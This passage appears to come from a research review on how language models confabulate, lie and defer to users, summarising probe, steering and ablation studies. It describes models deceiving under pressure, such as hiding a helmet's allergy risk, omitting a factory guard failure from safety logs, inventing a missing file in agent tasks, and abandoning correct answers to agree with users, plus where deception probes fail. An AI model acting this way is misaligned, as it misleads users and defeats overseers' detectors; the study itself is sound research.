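*margin = highest score for a word that begins an answer − highest score for a word that begins an abstention*

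A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin detected unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones. But the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions while also pushing all of them open, or all of them closed. The responsible components were those whose gates did not move with this push, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favored answering tended to act earlier than those that favored abstaining. Even when a model ended up abstaining, the running total favored answering through the first 80% of its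 layers.

That is nearly the reverse of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and familiarity cancels it. The two results may not conflict, since Lindsey and colleagues studied a few questions about names in one model. In the ten-model study, removing the components labeled as promoting an answer made the models answer *more* often, flipping 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, besides promoting an answer, these components separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

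Models also differ in whether they refuse or make up an answer by default. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked small models about invented places and things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A Llama model refused every time and a Qwen model refused 40% of the time, while a Gemma model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split on little-known people, where one cluster of models often refuses and another always produces a confident biography. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding requests that nobody could satisfy, and the share of responses with ungrounded code ranged from 23% to 90% across models. Given this variation, language models in general are unlikely to have a built-in default of either kind.

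### Wrong answers that look like recall

The Karpathy error involved a familiar name and a wrong fact. Cheang and colleagues tried to separate such errors from ones like Brenda Johnston's. They wrote 12,293 prompts from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded the most likely answer from Llama-3-8B and from a Mistral model of similar size. For each wrong answer, they ran the prompt again and blocked attention to the subject's name, so that the model could not use information from the name when processing later words.

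They then measured how far the model's probabilities had shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

*JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)*

KL measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, so it is zero if the block changes nothing. If the KL for an error was larger than the average for correct answers, Cheang and colleagues called the error "associated", because the model had relied heavily on the subject. They called the other errors "unassociated". Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and the split for Mistral was similar.

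An associated error might be the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Texts mention him with that city so often that the two are strongly linked, but the link is not about his birthplace. Cheang and colleagues tested whether several kinds of detector could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
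|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

On Llama, every detector did well on unassociated errors (0.86 to 0.93) and poorly on associated ones (0.48 to 0.69). The probability the model gave its answer did not help detect associated errors, because the model was about as confident in them as in correct answers.

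In the last row, popularity means monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. It reached 0.87 for unassociated errors on Llama without using the model's activations. The best probe did only slightly better, so much of what the probes picked up may have been how obscure the subject was. Unassociated errors fell from 94% of Llama's answers on the least popular subjects to 34% on the most popular, while associated errors rose from 1% to 14%. Associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, are therefore more common on the subjects that people are likely to ask about.

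Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore treated associated errors much like correct answers. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

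Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the way the groups were defined. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for their heavy reliance on the subject, so attention from the subject should be expected to matter for these errors, as they acknowledge. They regard two other interventions, on the activations at the name and at the last word, as independent confirmation. The intervention at the name isn't fully independent, since attention carries information from there to the answer. The cutoff, which is the average for correct answers, is also somewhat arbitrary, because some correct answers must fall below it. The poor results of the detectors and the refusal training are better evidence of the similarity, because they don't follow from the definition.

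A sincere error can therefore look like correct recall in the model's internal computation. If a model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931, it can retrieve that date by the same three steps that would have retrieved the correct one, 1937. A probe that detects recall would classify both answers as recall, so someone would have to check them against an outside source to find the false one.

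Not every associated error is sincere, though. A model that answers "Chicago" may also have "Honolulu" stored and give that answer when the question is worded differently. Cheang and colleagues took only one answer per prompt, so they could not tell whether the model had a better one.

### Having the answer and not giving it

Simhi and colleagues did make that check in their trivia experiments. Between 4% and 24% of the reliably correct answers became wrong when the prompt changed. The rate was usually highest when the prompt included wrong answers to other questions, but even when the prompt asked for factual and precise answers and gave one worked example, 4% to 12% became wrong. Under that prompt, a Llama model that had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal switched to the Arctic fox, and a Mistral model that had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean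 switched to the Pacific.

Errors like these last two don't fit a scheme of ignorance, lying and indifference to truth, since the model has the answer and the prompt asks for accuracy. They meet the definition of knowing misreports, but "knowing" may be too strong, because the definition is based on what a model can do over several attempts and the error happens in one. On that attempt the model may have retrieved "polar bear" and then overridden it, or it may never have retrieved it.

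Simhi and colleagues found some sign that errors a model makes despite knowing the answer differ internally from errors of ignorance. They trained a linear classifier to sort activations into those two groups and a third for correct answers. It was right about half the time under the milder prompts and 60% to 70% of the time when the prompt included wrong answers, against 33% for guessing. This suggests that the groups differ somewhat, but it doesn't show whether retrieval or a later step failed. The model's confidence doesn't show this either, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer even when it has the right one. *HACK*, also by Simhi and colleagues, therefore treats certainty and knowledge as separate axes.

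Retrieval failures may be very common in stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analyzed 4 million responses from 13 models, distinguishing facts that a model had not encoded (empty shelves) from facts that it had encoded but could not always recall (lost keys). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in the benchmark. Many errors that earlier evaluations would have attributed to missing knowledge were failures of recall, and letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial fraction of them.

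Those percentages apply to the facts in one benchmark, and the date of an obscure bridge could easily be among the few that a model lacks. Still, they suggest that "the model doesn't know" covers two situations. A model that never stored the date needs a source, while one that stored it but can't retrieve it may only need more time to reason. The two situations could look much the same at the moment of answering, since in both the model has no date to work with.

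### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, offers an explanation of why a model that doesn't know a date writes one anyway. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. *Nature* published a version of the work in April 2026.

The first part concerns text prediction. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can double as such a judge if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half errors, and prove that

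*error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ*

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Ordinary training to predict text also tends to make δ small. When both are small, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write many false ones, even if its training texts contained no mistakes.

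Birthdays and opening dates follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has missed by using a method of Alan Turing's, which infers how much remains unseen from the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training texts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

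This result doesn't make confabulation inevitable. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, although it would predict text poorly. Post-training could therefore teach a model to abstain. According to the second part of the explanation, it often fails to because right-or-wrong marking favors even an unlikely guess over "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

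They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

The argument shows that benchmarks create an incentive to guess, but not how strongly developers' training follows the benchmarks. The behavior of many models is consistent with this incentive. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 54% of responses to impossible requests were ungrounded code and 31% were refusals, while only one of 1,547 responses to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal. Models trained where guessing carries little penalty and abstaining loses marks would err towards answering. The variation between models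 shows that developers can resist the incentive to some extent.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

If a probe can detect that an answer is likely to be wrong, an obvious next step is to steer the model away from it. Roy, Misra and colleagues tried this in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), using 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They added the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones at one layer, just before the answer began, and tested six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

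The probes were not very good detectors, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its answer was a better guide, but a probe can give a warning before the model writes anything.

Missing knowledge explains part of the failure to correct wrong answers. Roy and colleagues added the same direction for every question, so it could not supply the specific facts a model lacked, such as 1937 for one bridge and a different year for the next. The two smallest models answered only 10% to 13% of the questions correctly, so they probably lacked most of the answers.

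This explanation is less convincing for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which answered 64% correctly. Some of its roughly 180 errors were probably on questions it could have answered, and in *HACK*, steering repaired a minority of such errors. Here steering corrected none, even when Roy and colleagues let the models pick their words partly at random, which might have corrected a few by luck. That suggests a problem with the intervention. Roy and colleagues accept that steering at a single layer and position may have been badly calibrated, and say that their experiments can't distinguish this from the possibility that the direction has no causal role.

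They also counted only correct answers as successes, so if steering had led a model to write "I don't know", that would have counted as a failure.

Galeone and colleagues measured refusals on questions about things that do not exist, so no model could have known the answers. A probe on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model separated invented subjects from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onward. Yet adding the direction between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less often. Neither amplifying a feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 times nor switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the groups changed any refusals. Missing knowledge can't explain these results, since a model can decline to state a fact without knowing it.

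Their explanation is that detecting an unfamiliar subject and refusing to answer correspond to different directions. They built one direction from words that begin cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", and another from words that begin refusals. The angle between them was about 83 degrees. Tilting the cautious direction 15 degrees toward refusal raised the refusal rate on questions about subtle inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. However, they did not test the untilted direction on the harder questions about subtle inventions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented subjects, the model refused 85% of the time with the untilted direction and 90% with the tilted one, so the angle may matter less than the result suggests.

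These failures are hard to reconcile with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who made the same small Gemma model refuse almost every time by steering with a direction for unknown subjects. One likely reason is that Ferrando's group steered at the name itself, using a direction from the middle layers at about twice the normal size of the activations there. Galeone and colleagues mostly intervened in the last six of 26 layers, after the model had largely finished moving information from the name. The ten-model study by Nguyen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. When they amplified the late components that favor abstaining by up to three times, unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate unsupported answers.

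The circuit's activations nevertheless contained the information needed for a better decision. A small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on them was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at choosing between answering and abstaining, and it cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. Many unsupported answers thus occur because the model lacks the fact and its signal that something is missing has too little influence on what it writes. These answers are still confabulations, because the model has no better answer to hold back, but they have something in common with indifference to truth, because the model barely uses the signal it has.

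## Lying against a known answer

Unlike a model that confabulates, a model that lies about the bridge has the true date, 1937, available. It has to obtain that date, as an honest model would, but it also has to represent the aim of misleading someone and choose a false date that a reader could believe, such as 1931 rather than 1492.

### The steps in composing a lie

True-or-false questions show the first two steps most clearly, because each has only one wrong answer to choose. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to lie about simple facts. With the prompts that worked best, it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model must have identified which statements were true and then reversed its answers.

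Campbell and colleagues also trained probes on individual attention heads to detect whether a statement was true. Before about layer 23, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs. In later layers, many had accuracy as low as 10% on lying runs, so they classified true statements as false. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it around layers 19 to 23.

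A model told to lie doesn't always lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told seven models to assess statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B was right 10% of the time, a small Gemma model 49% and a Mistral model 92%. Only the Llama model was clearly lying. The Mistral model mostly ignored the instruction, and the Gemma model may have given one fixed answer, as two of Jayabahu's models did with rivals.

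Open-ended questions also require the model to choose among many false answers. *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* (Dombrowski and Corlouer, 2024) examined this with the "logit lens", which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. When a 7-billion-parameter model lied, the probability of its eventual answer rose in later layers and reached a lower level than when it told the truth. Its probabilities were also more spread out. That fits the idea that lying takes more computation, but it may only reflect that a question has many false answers and few true ones.

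### Where a model prepares its lie

*Can LLMs Lie?* gives the most detailed account of how a model arrives at a particular false answer. Huan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual questions, such as the capital of Australia, both plainly and with an instruction to lie. They scored the two conditions as follows:

*P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth), when the question is plain*

*P(lying) = 1 − P(truth), when the prompt asks for a lie*

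P(truth) is the total probability the model gives to correct answers. The formula is the same in both conditions, so only the prompt separates a lie from a hallucination. The main test of attention heads used questions that the model rarely got wrong when asked plainly, to make sure it knew the answers.

A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These template tokens contain nothing about the question, but the model runs every layer on them. Huan and colleagues applied the logit lens to the prompt asking for a lie about Australia. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra". At one of the template tokens after it, the candidates were "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and at the last token the model predicted "Melbourne". They call this "rehearsal". An honest model also rehearses, predicting "Canberra" several times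 before it answers, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the template tokens have a special role in lying.

They therefore switched parts of the model off. Over 200 questions, they set the output of the MLPs at the template tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and scored how convincing the resulting lies were. Doing this in roughly the first 15 layers made the model a much worse liar, and it often told the truth instead. They also blocked attention between particular parts of the prompt, which suggested a sequence:

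1. Around layer 10, the template tokens take in the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they take in the instruction to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token reads the combined result, and the model begins its answer.

Long and colleagues found a matching change in the same model using a different method. On statements about cities, the model's activations under deceptive and truthful instructions diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while truthful and neutral instructions produced similar activations. Huan and colleagues found a similar structure in somewhat later layers of a Qwen model.

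When they repeated the interventions on plain questions, switching off the MLPs or the attention at the template tokens had little effect. The one visible dip, around layer 2, occurred because the model worded correct answers differently and their automatic scoring missed them. They conclude that the model uses the template tokens as a scratchpad only when it lies.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because lying differs from answering a plain question in more than honesty. Answering a plain question requires one fact, which the model had already retrieved by the question mark, whereas lying requires the subject, the instruction and a new city. Asking for "an Australian city that is not the capital" would require the same three things without any dishonesty, but the control did not include such a request. The template tokens may be where this model handles any instruction that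 rules out the obvious answer.

### Switching off twelve heads

Attention heads differ greatly in how much they matter to lying. Huan and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time in layers 13 and 15 and found that zeroing most of them had almost no effect on lying. They then searched the whole model greedily, repeatedly finding the head whose removal reduced lying most and leaving it off while they looked for the next.

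When told to lie, the model answered more than 90% of the test questions incorrectly. Turning off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced this to less than about 10%, which matched its hallucination rate when it was asked the same questions plainly. The effect carried over to longer answers. When a prompt asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads turned off, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

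Campbell and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023 using activation patching. They copied the output of 46 heads from an honest run into a lying one, which raised accuracy on scientific facts from about 4% to 83%, though accuracy on statements about inventions reached only 40%. Copying from an honest run could also carry over the correct answer. Setting a head to zero supplies no answer, so the true answers in the newer experiment must have come from the rest of the model. The 12 heads therefore look like part of a mechanism that overrides knowledge held elsewhere in the model.

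Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage removes one ability and spares another. The experiment followed this pattern, since the intervention removed the lies but left roughly the usual number of ordinary errors. If a single mechanism produced both, switching it off might also have reduced the errors below their usual rate.

The result holds, but it is weaker than it sounds. The model seldom got these questions wrong, so its error rate had little room to fall. The hallucination rate also came from the intact model answering plain questions. Huan and colleagues did not test the altered model on facts it had never learned, which is where confabulation occurs. A further experiment could switch off the same 12 heads, ask about an obscure bridge, and check whether the model makes up a date as often as before. If it did, that would be much better evidence that lying and confabulation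 are separate. An intervention that stopped the guessing but left the model able to lie would complete the case.

Their map of the model's activations supports the same conclusion, since wrong answers to plain questions generally lay closer to correct answers than to lies. But every lie in that comparison followed a prompt asking for one, so some of the distance may come from the wording of the prompts.

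The heads may not be specialized for lying. They might carry the instruction to lie, in which case removing them would make the model behave as if the prompt had never asked for a lie. Heads used in lying may also be used in other behaviors, including sycophancy, as *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* argues.

Steering had a weaker but more adjustable effect. When prompts asked for lies, pushing activations in layers 10 to 15 along an honesty direction raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61.3% to 59.7%.

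The direction also affected lies that the model told without being asked to lie. In one simulation, the model was selling a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users. Without steering, it told a customer with sensitive skin that "only a tiny fraction" of cyclists had experienced issues. With steering, it disclosed the reactions in its first reply to the customer's question.

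### Lies that nobody asked for

The helmet example suggests that lies told on instruction and lies told under other pressures have something in common. Josiah Luikham tested this in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt gave the model a role and a fact, then a user asked about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt also included an instruction to answer honestly, deceive by fabrication (stating something false), or deceive by omission (leaving out something relevant).

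The spontaneous version gave the model only a reason to deceive. In one prompt, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker. Reporting the failure will bring heavy fines and a stop-work order. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Another language model then judged whether each reply was honest.

Luikham trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on the other. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on honest replies and the accuracy on deceptive replies, so guessing scores 0.5.

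| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous replies | Instructed replies | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous replies | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| End of instructed prompts | Spontaneous replies | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| End of spontaneous prompts | End of spontaneous prompts | 0.53 | 0.60 |

A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly. A probe trained on instructed deception was worse at detecting spontaneous deception, and did best when it was trained on the end of the prompt instead of the reply. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that detects them can also detect the more obvious ones. The instructed examples may also have made training too easy, because their labels came directly from the wording of the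 prompts.

In the last row, a linear probe at the end of a spontaneous prompt could barely predict whether the model was about to deceive. In the smaller Llama model, by contrast, instructed lies formed at the template tokens before the reply began. Perhaps a model given only an incentive to deceive settles on doing so as it writes, although the information could already be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

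In its replies to spontaneous prompts, the model omitted facts much more than it fabricated them, averaging 50 for omission and 6 for fabrication on a scale of 0 to 100. Omission is a way to deceive without composing a lie. A log that never mentions the guard failure need not contradict anything the model knows, so it may not count as a knowing misreport.

Probes that classified the type of deception transferred poorly from instructed to spontaneous replies. Those trained on instructed replies correctly labeled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while those trained on spontaneous replies correctly labeled 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

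To steer the model, Luikham took directions from the end of the prompt and applied them in layers 19 to 32. The next table gives the average deception score for each combination. In the "toward deception" columns, the instructed prompts told the model to be honest.

| Prompts and type of deception | Before steering | Away from deception, instructed direction | Away from deception, spontaneous direction | Toward deception, instructed direction | Toward deception, spontaneous direction |
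|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6 | 1 | 4 | 85 | 46 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 50 | 17 | 14 | 76 | 88 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 93 (told to deceive), 0 (told to be honest) | 7 | 38 | 78 | 22 |
| Instructed, omission | 80 (told to deceive), 1 (told to be honest) | 14 | 40 | 82 | 81 |

The instructed direction also worked on spontaneous prompts, and the spontaneous direction on instructed ones, though the instructed direction was usually stronger. Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham also looked at only the scenarios where it had occurred. The instructed direction made 97% of those replies honest, and the spontaneous direction 86%. Random directions made 35% honest on average, so a good part of the effect doesn't depend on using either direction.

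The similarity between the instructed and spontaneous directions is harder to interpret. Averaged over the reply, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance, which suggests a shared component. At the end of the prompt, the similarity at the same layer was only 0.05 and 0.01, yet the directions from that position steered the model best. Two nearly unrelated directions may suppress the same behavior, perhaps because they act on different inputs to a common later step. However, the similarity figures come from layer 35, just beyond the layers used for steering.

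In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover got much stronger steering from uninstructed deception. Glover, who founded the company behind the work, built a direction from scenarios in which models had a reason to hide something but weren't told to. Glover then tested it on four models, using prompts that told them to hide a problem. At most 7% of replies were honest without steering, compared with 77% to 99% with it. Glover argues that a direction built from instructed lies may represent obedience to the word "lie".

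These are a founder's own results, but they show how much depends on the method. Glover's direction could detect deception in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but restored honesty in only three to nine. The weaker effect of the spontaneous direction in Luikham's experiment may therefore reflect where and how it was applied more than a difference between the two kinds of deception. Together, the results suggest that the two kinds share some but not all of their processing, at least in the models tested.

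In longer tasks, deception can develop over many steps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The model could report the problem or cover it up, for example by making up the file. The prompts did not tell it to deceive. A detector that read the model's activations predicted which it would do with an AUROC of 0.90, even without the last seven steps before the deception became visible. Detectors did no better than chance after the first step of a task, but averaged 0.80 after ten steps.

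Li and colleagues then steered the runs that the detector had flagged. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive without steering, 121 became honest, while 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. The signal evidently has some influence on what the model does. But the deceptive label describes behavior rather than intent and includes guessing, so some of these runs may be closer to confabulation than to lying.

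### Lying or acting a part

If a person asks a model to "tell a lie" about Australia's capital and it answers "Melbourne", the answer deceives nobody, because its only reader is the person who asked for a lie. On the traditional definition, the answer is therefore no more a lie than an actor's lines are. It counts as a lie here only because an instruction to mislead produced it.

Before these experiments, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that apparent deception by a model be described as role-play, to avoid ascribing human characteristics that the model lacks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model playing a deceptive character may have no deceptive intent for a detector to find. The paper also reports that larger and newer models generally described most scenarios in a popular honesty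 test as unconvincing when asked how plausible the scenarios were.

A truth signal inside a model can't distinguish lying from role-playing, because the model can represent the truth while doing either. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play historical figures such as Darwin, and used probes to score false claims that the figure would have believed. On a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1, training the model to play the part raised the scores of those claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model maintained the claims 14% of the time.

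The comparison case was "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. That training raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Playing a part therefore seems to change a model's statements much more than what it represents as true. The probes scored claims that fit the character somewhat higher than other falsehoods, so playing a part also has some effect on what the model represents as true.

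von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, reached a similar result with falsehoods that the models wrote themselves, while playing characters such as a flat-earther. Many existing probes failed, partly because they had learned to read compliance with the prompt. But a new probe could still separate true answers from false ones when both followed the same character prompt, with an AUROC of 0.98. von Klinski and colleagues call the false answers lies because they contradict what the default assistant would say, and because a user who reads one gets the same misinformation whatever the model was doing. That is a reasonable choice for safety, but it sets aside the difference between acting and deceiving.

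A liar, unlike an actor, aims to change what someone believes, and most of these experiments do not isolate that aim. Luikham's instructed prompts come closer than a bare request for a lie, because the order to lie is in the system prompt and a separate user asks the question. But the spontaneous prompts also assign the model a role, and Luikham did not confirm that the scenarios were realistic. The component shared by instructed and spontaneous deception could therefore be part of playing a character.

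A more direct test would be to vary what the reader knows. If the prompt says the reader already has the document about the bridge, answering 1931 will no longer mislead them. A model that is trying to deceive then has a reason to change its answer, while one that is only playing a liar can keep writing 1931.

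## Agreeing with a user against a known answer

When a user insists that the bridge opened in 1931, a model may agree for either of two reasons. It may take the date from the question without comparing it with the document, and so fail to detect the mistake. Or it may have the right date, 1937, but agree with the user because the user said otherwise, and only this case has much in common with lying.

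### Checking what the model knew

Both accounts apply only if the model could have answered 1937. If it could not, its agreement may be ignorance, so researchers first have to ask it the same question neutrally.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sorts each trial by whether the model answered correctly before any pressure and whether it then abandoned its answer. It counts a trial as true sycophancy only if the model abandoned a correct answer.

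A model may answer a question correctly by luck, especially with four options to choose from. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept a question only if the model gave the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one and chose it in at least 40 of 50 random samples. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) started with 2,476 multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and engineering. To guard against a model that favors a letter instead of an answer, they kept only the questions it still got right when they swapped the letter or the wording of the correct option with that of each wrong one.

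Tests that don't check whether a model knew the answer overstate how often it abandons a known answer to agree with a user. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model changed its answer to 19.8% of economics questions when a user pushed back, but to only 13.5% of those on which it had been completely certain. Certainty is an imperfect filter, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

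### What a stated opinion does

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven fairly small models four-choice questions from MMLU. Before each question, the user stated an incorrect belief about the answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%.

These rates cover all the questions, whether or not the model knew the answer. A model that rejects the user's answer has three options left. When the user claimed to be a beginner, the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMoE models picked the correct one in 68% to 83% of such cases. Pythia, OPT and Falcon did so in only 30% to 33%, no better than chance, so they apparently did not know the material. Falcon agreed with the user about 90% of the time, but little of that agreement can have gone against an answer it knew.

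Wang and colleagues also varied who held the opinion. The user's claimed expertise (beginner, intermediate or advanced) changed the rate of agreement by less than 5 percentage points in six of the models and by about 7 in Pythia. Attributing the opinion to somebody else usually had a larger effect. Every model agreed less often when the prompt said "they believe" instead of "I believe", by 5 to 26 points depending on the model and the claimed expertise.

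Wang and colleagues conclude that models ignore expertise because they do not represent it internally, citing the large overlap between Llama's last-layer activations for the three levels of expertise. Their results for third-person opinions don't fit that conclusion well. In the four models that seemed to know the material, an advanced third party got 6 to 11 points more agreement than a beginner did, so those models must have represented the difference. Perhaps a direct "I believe" has such a strong effect that expertise can add little to it.

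To find out where the opinion takes effect, they applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model. At each layer they scored every option *x*:

*score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)*

A logit is the raw number that a model converts into a probability. Here the logits are rescaled so that the option with the highest logit scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0. In Llama's first ten layers, the scores did not clearly favor any answer. Around layers 16 to 19, they began to favor the correct answer if the prompt contained only the question, and the user's answer if it also included the user's opinion. The model's overall predictions for the two kinds of prompt diverged only later, in the final layers.

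They then tried activation patching. Copying Llama's activations from a plain run into an opinion run reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they patched the last of the model's 32 layers, which comes close to copying the answer itself. The layer-by-layer scores are better evidence that the change happens in the later part of the model.

### Overridden or never formed

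Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge. But their readout suggests otherwise, and they acknowledge that with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". By contrast, the lying model that Huan and colleagues studied predicted the true answer before it settled on a false one.

The logit lens can't settle the matter, because it detects only preferences that the model could already express as output. Chen and colleagues looked for earlier signs of the user's opinion by comparing two ways of changing the model's answer from D to B. In the first, they added a user's opinion. In the second, they left out the opinion and swapped the labels on the two options, so that B became correct. The output changes in the same way in both cases, but the model defers to the user only in the first.

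At each layer, they copied the activations at the last token from the plain run into one of the changed runs. They measured the effect as

*recovery = (gap after patching − gap before patching) / (gap in the plain run − gap before patching)*

where the gap is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. A recovery of 0 means that patching did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

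When the labels were exchanged, patching Llama-3.1-8B had almost no effect before layer 17, so the model evidently retrieves its answer from that layer on. When the prompt included an opinion, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

Chen and colleagues traced the user's opinion to a small set of attention heads in the earlier layers. Probes on these heads could recover the user's answer but little about the correct one. In the later heads that retrieve the answer, probes found the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy and barely reduced its accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread over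 more heads.

On this evidence, a stated opinion changes which answer the model retrieves, rather than making it replace an answer it has already chosen. These measurements cover only what reaches the last token, so the model may still mark the right option elsewhere in the prompt.

Plain doubt works differently from a stated opinion. In another version, the model answered correctly and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without suggesting an alternative. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Eight of ten stayed the same when Chen and colleagues switched to questions without multiple-choice options, and again when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Several of the heads that mattered only for plain doubt carried the original, correct answer, and patching them helped to restore it. These heads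 therefore probably suppress the correct answer, which makes the effect of plain doubt much closer to an override.

A user who says "it was 1931" and one who asks "are you sure?" may lead the same model to give a wrong date through different computations. If the model answers 1937 when asked neutrally, both wrong answers count as knowing misreports. But when the user states a date, the model may never retrieve 1937 while answering.

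### Pressure or evidence

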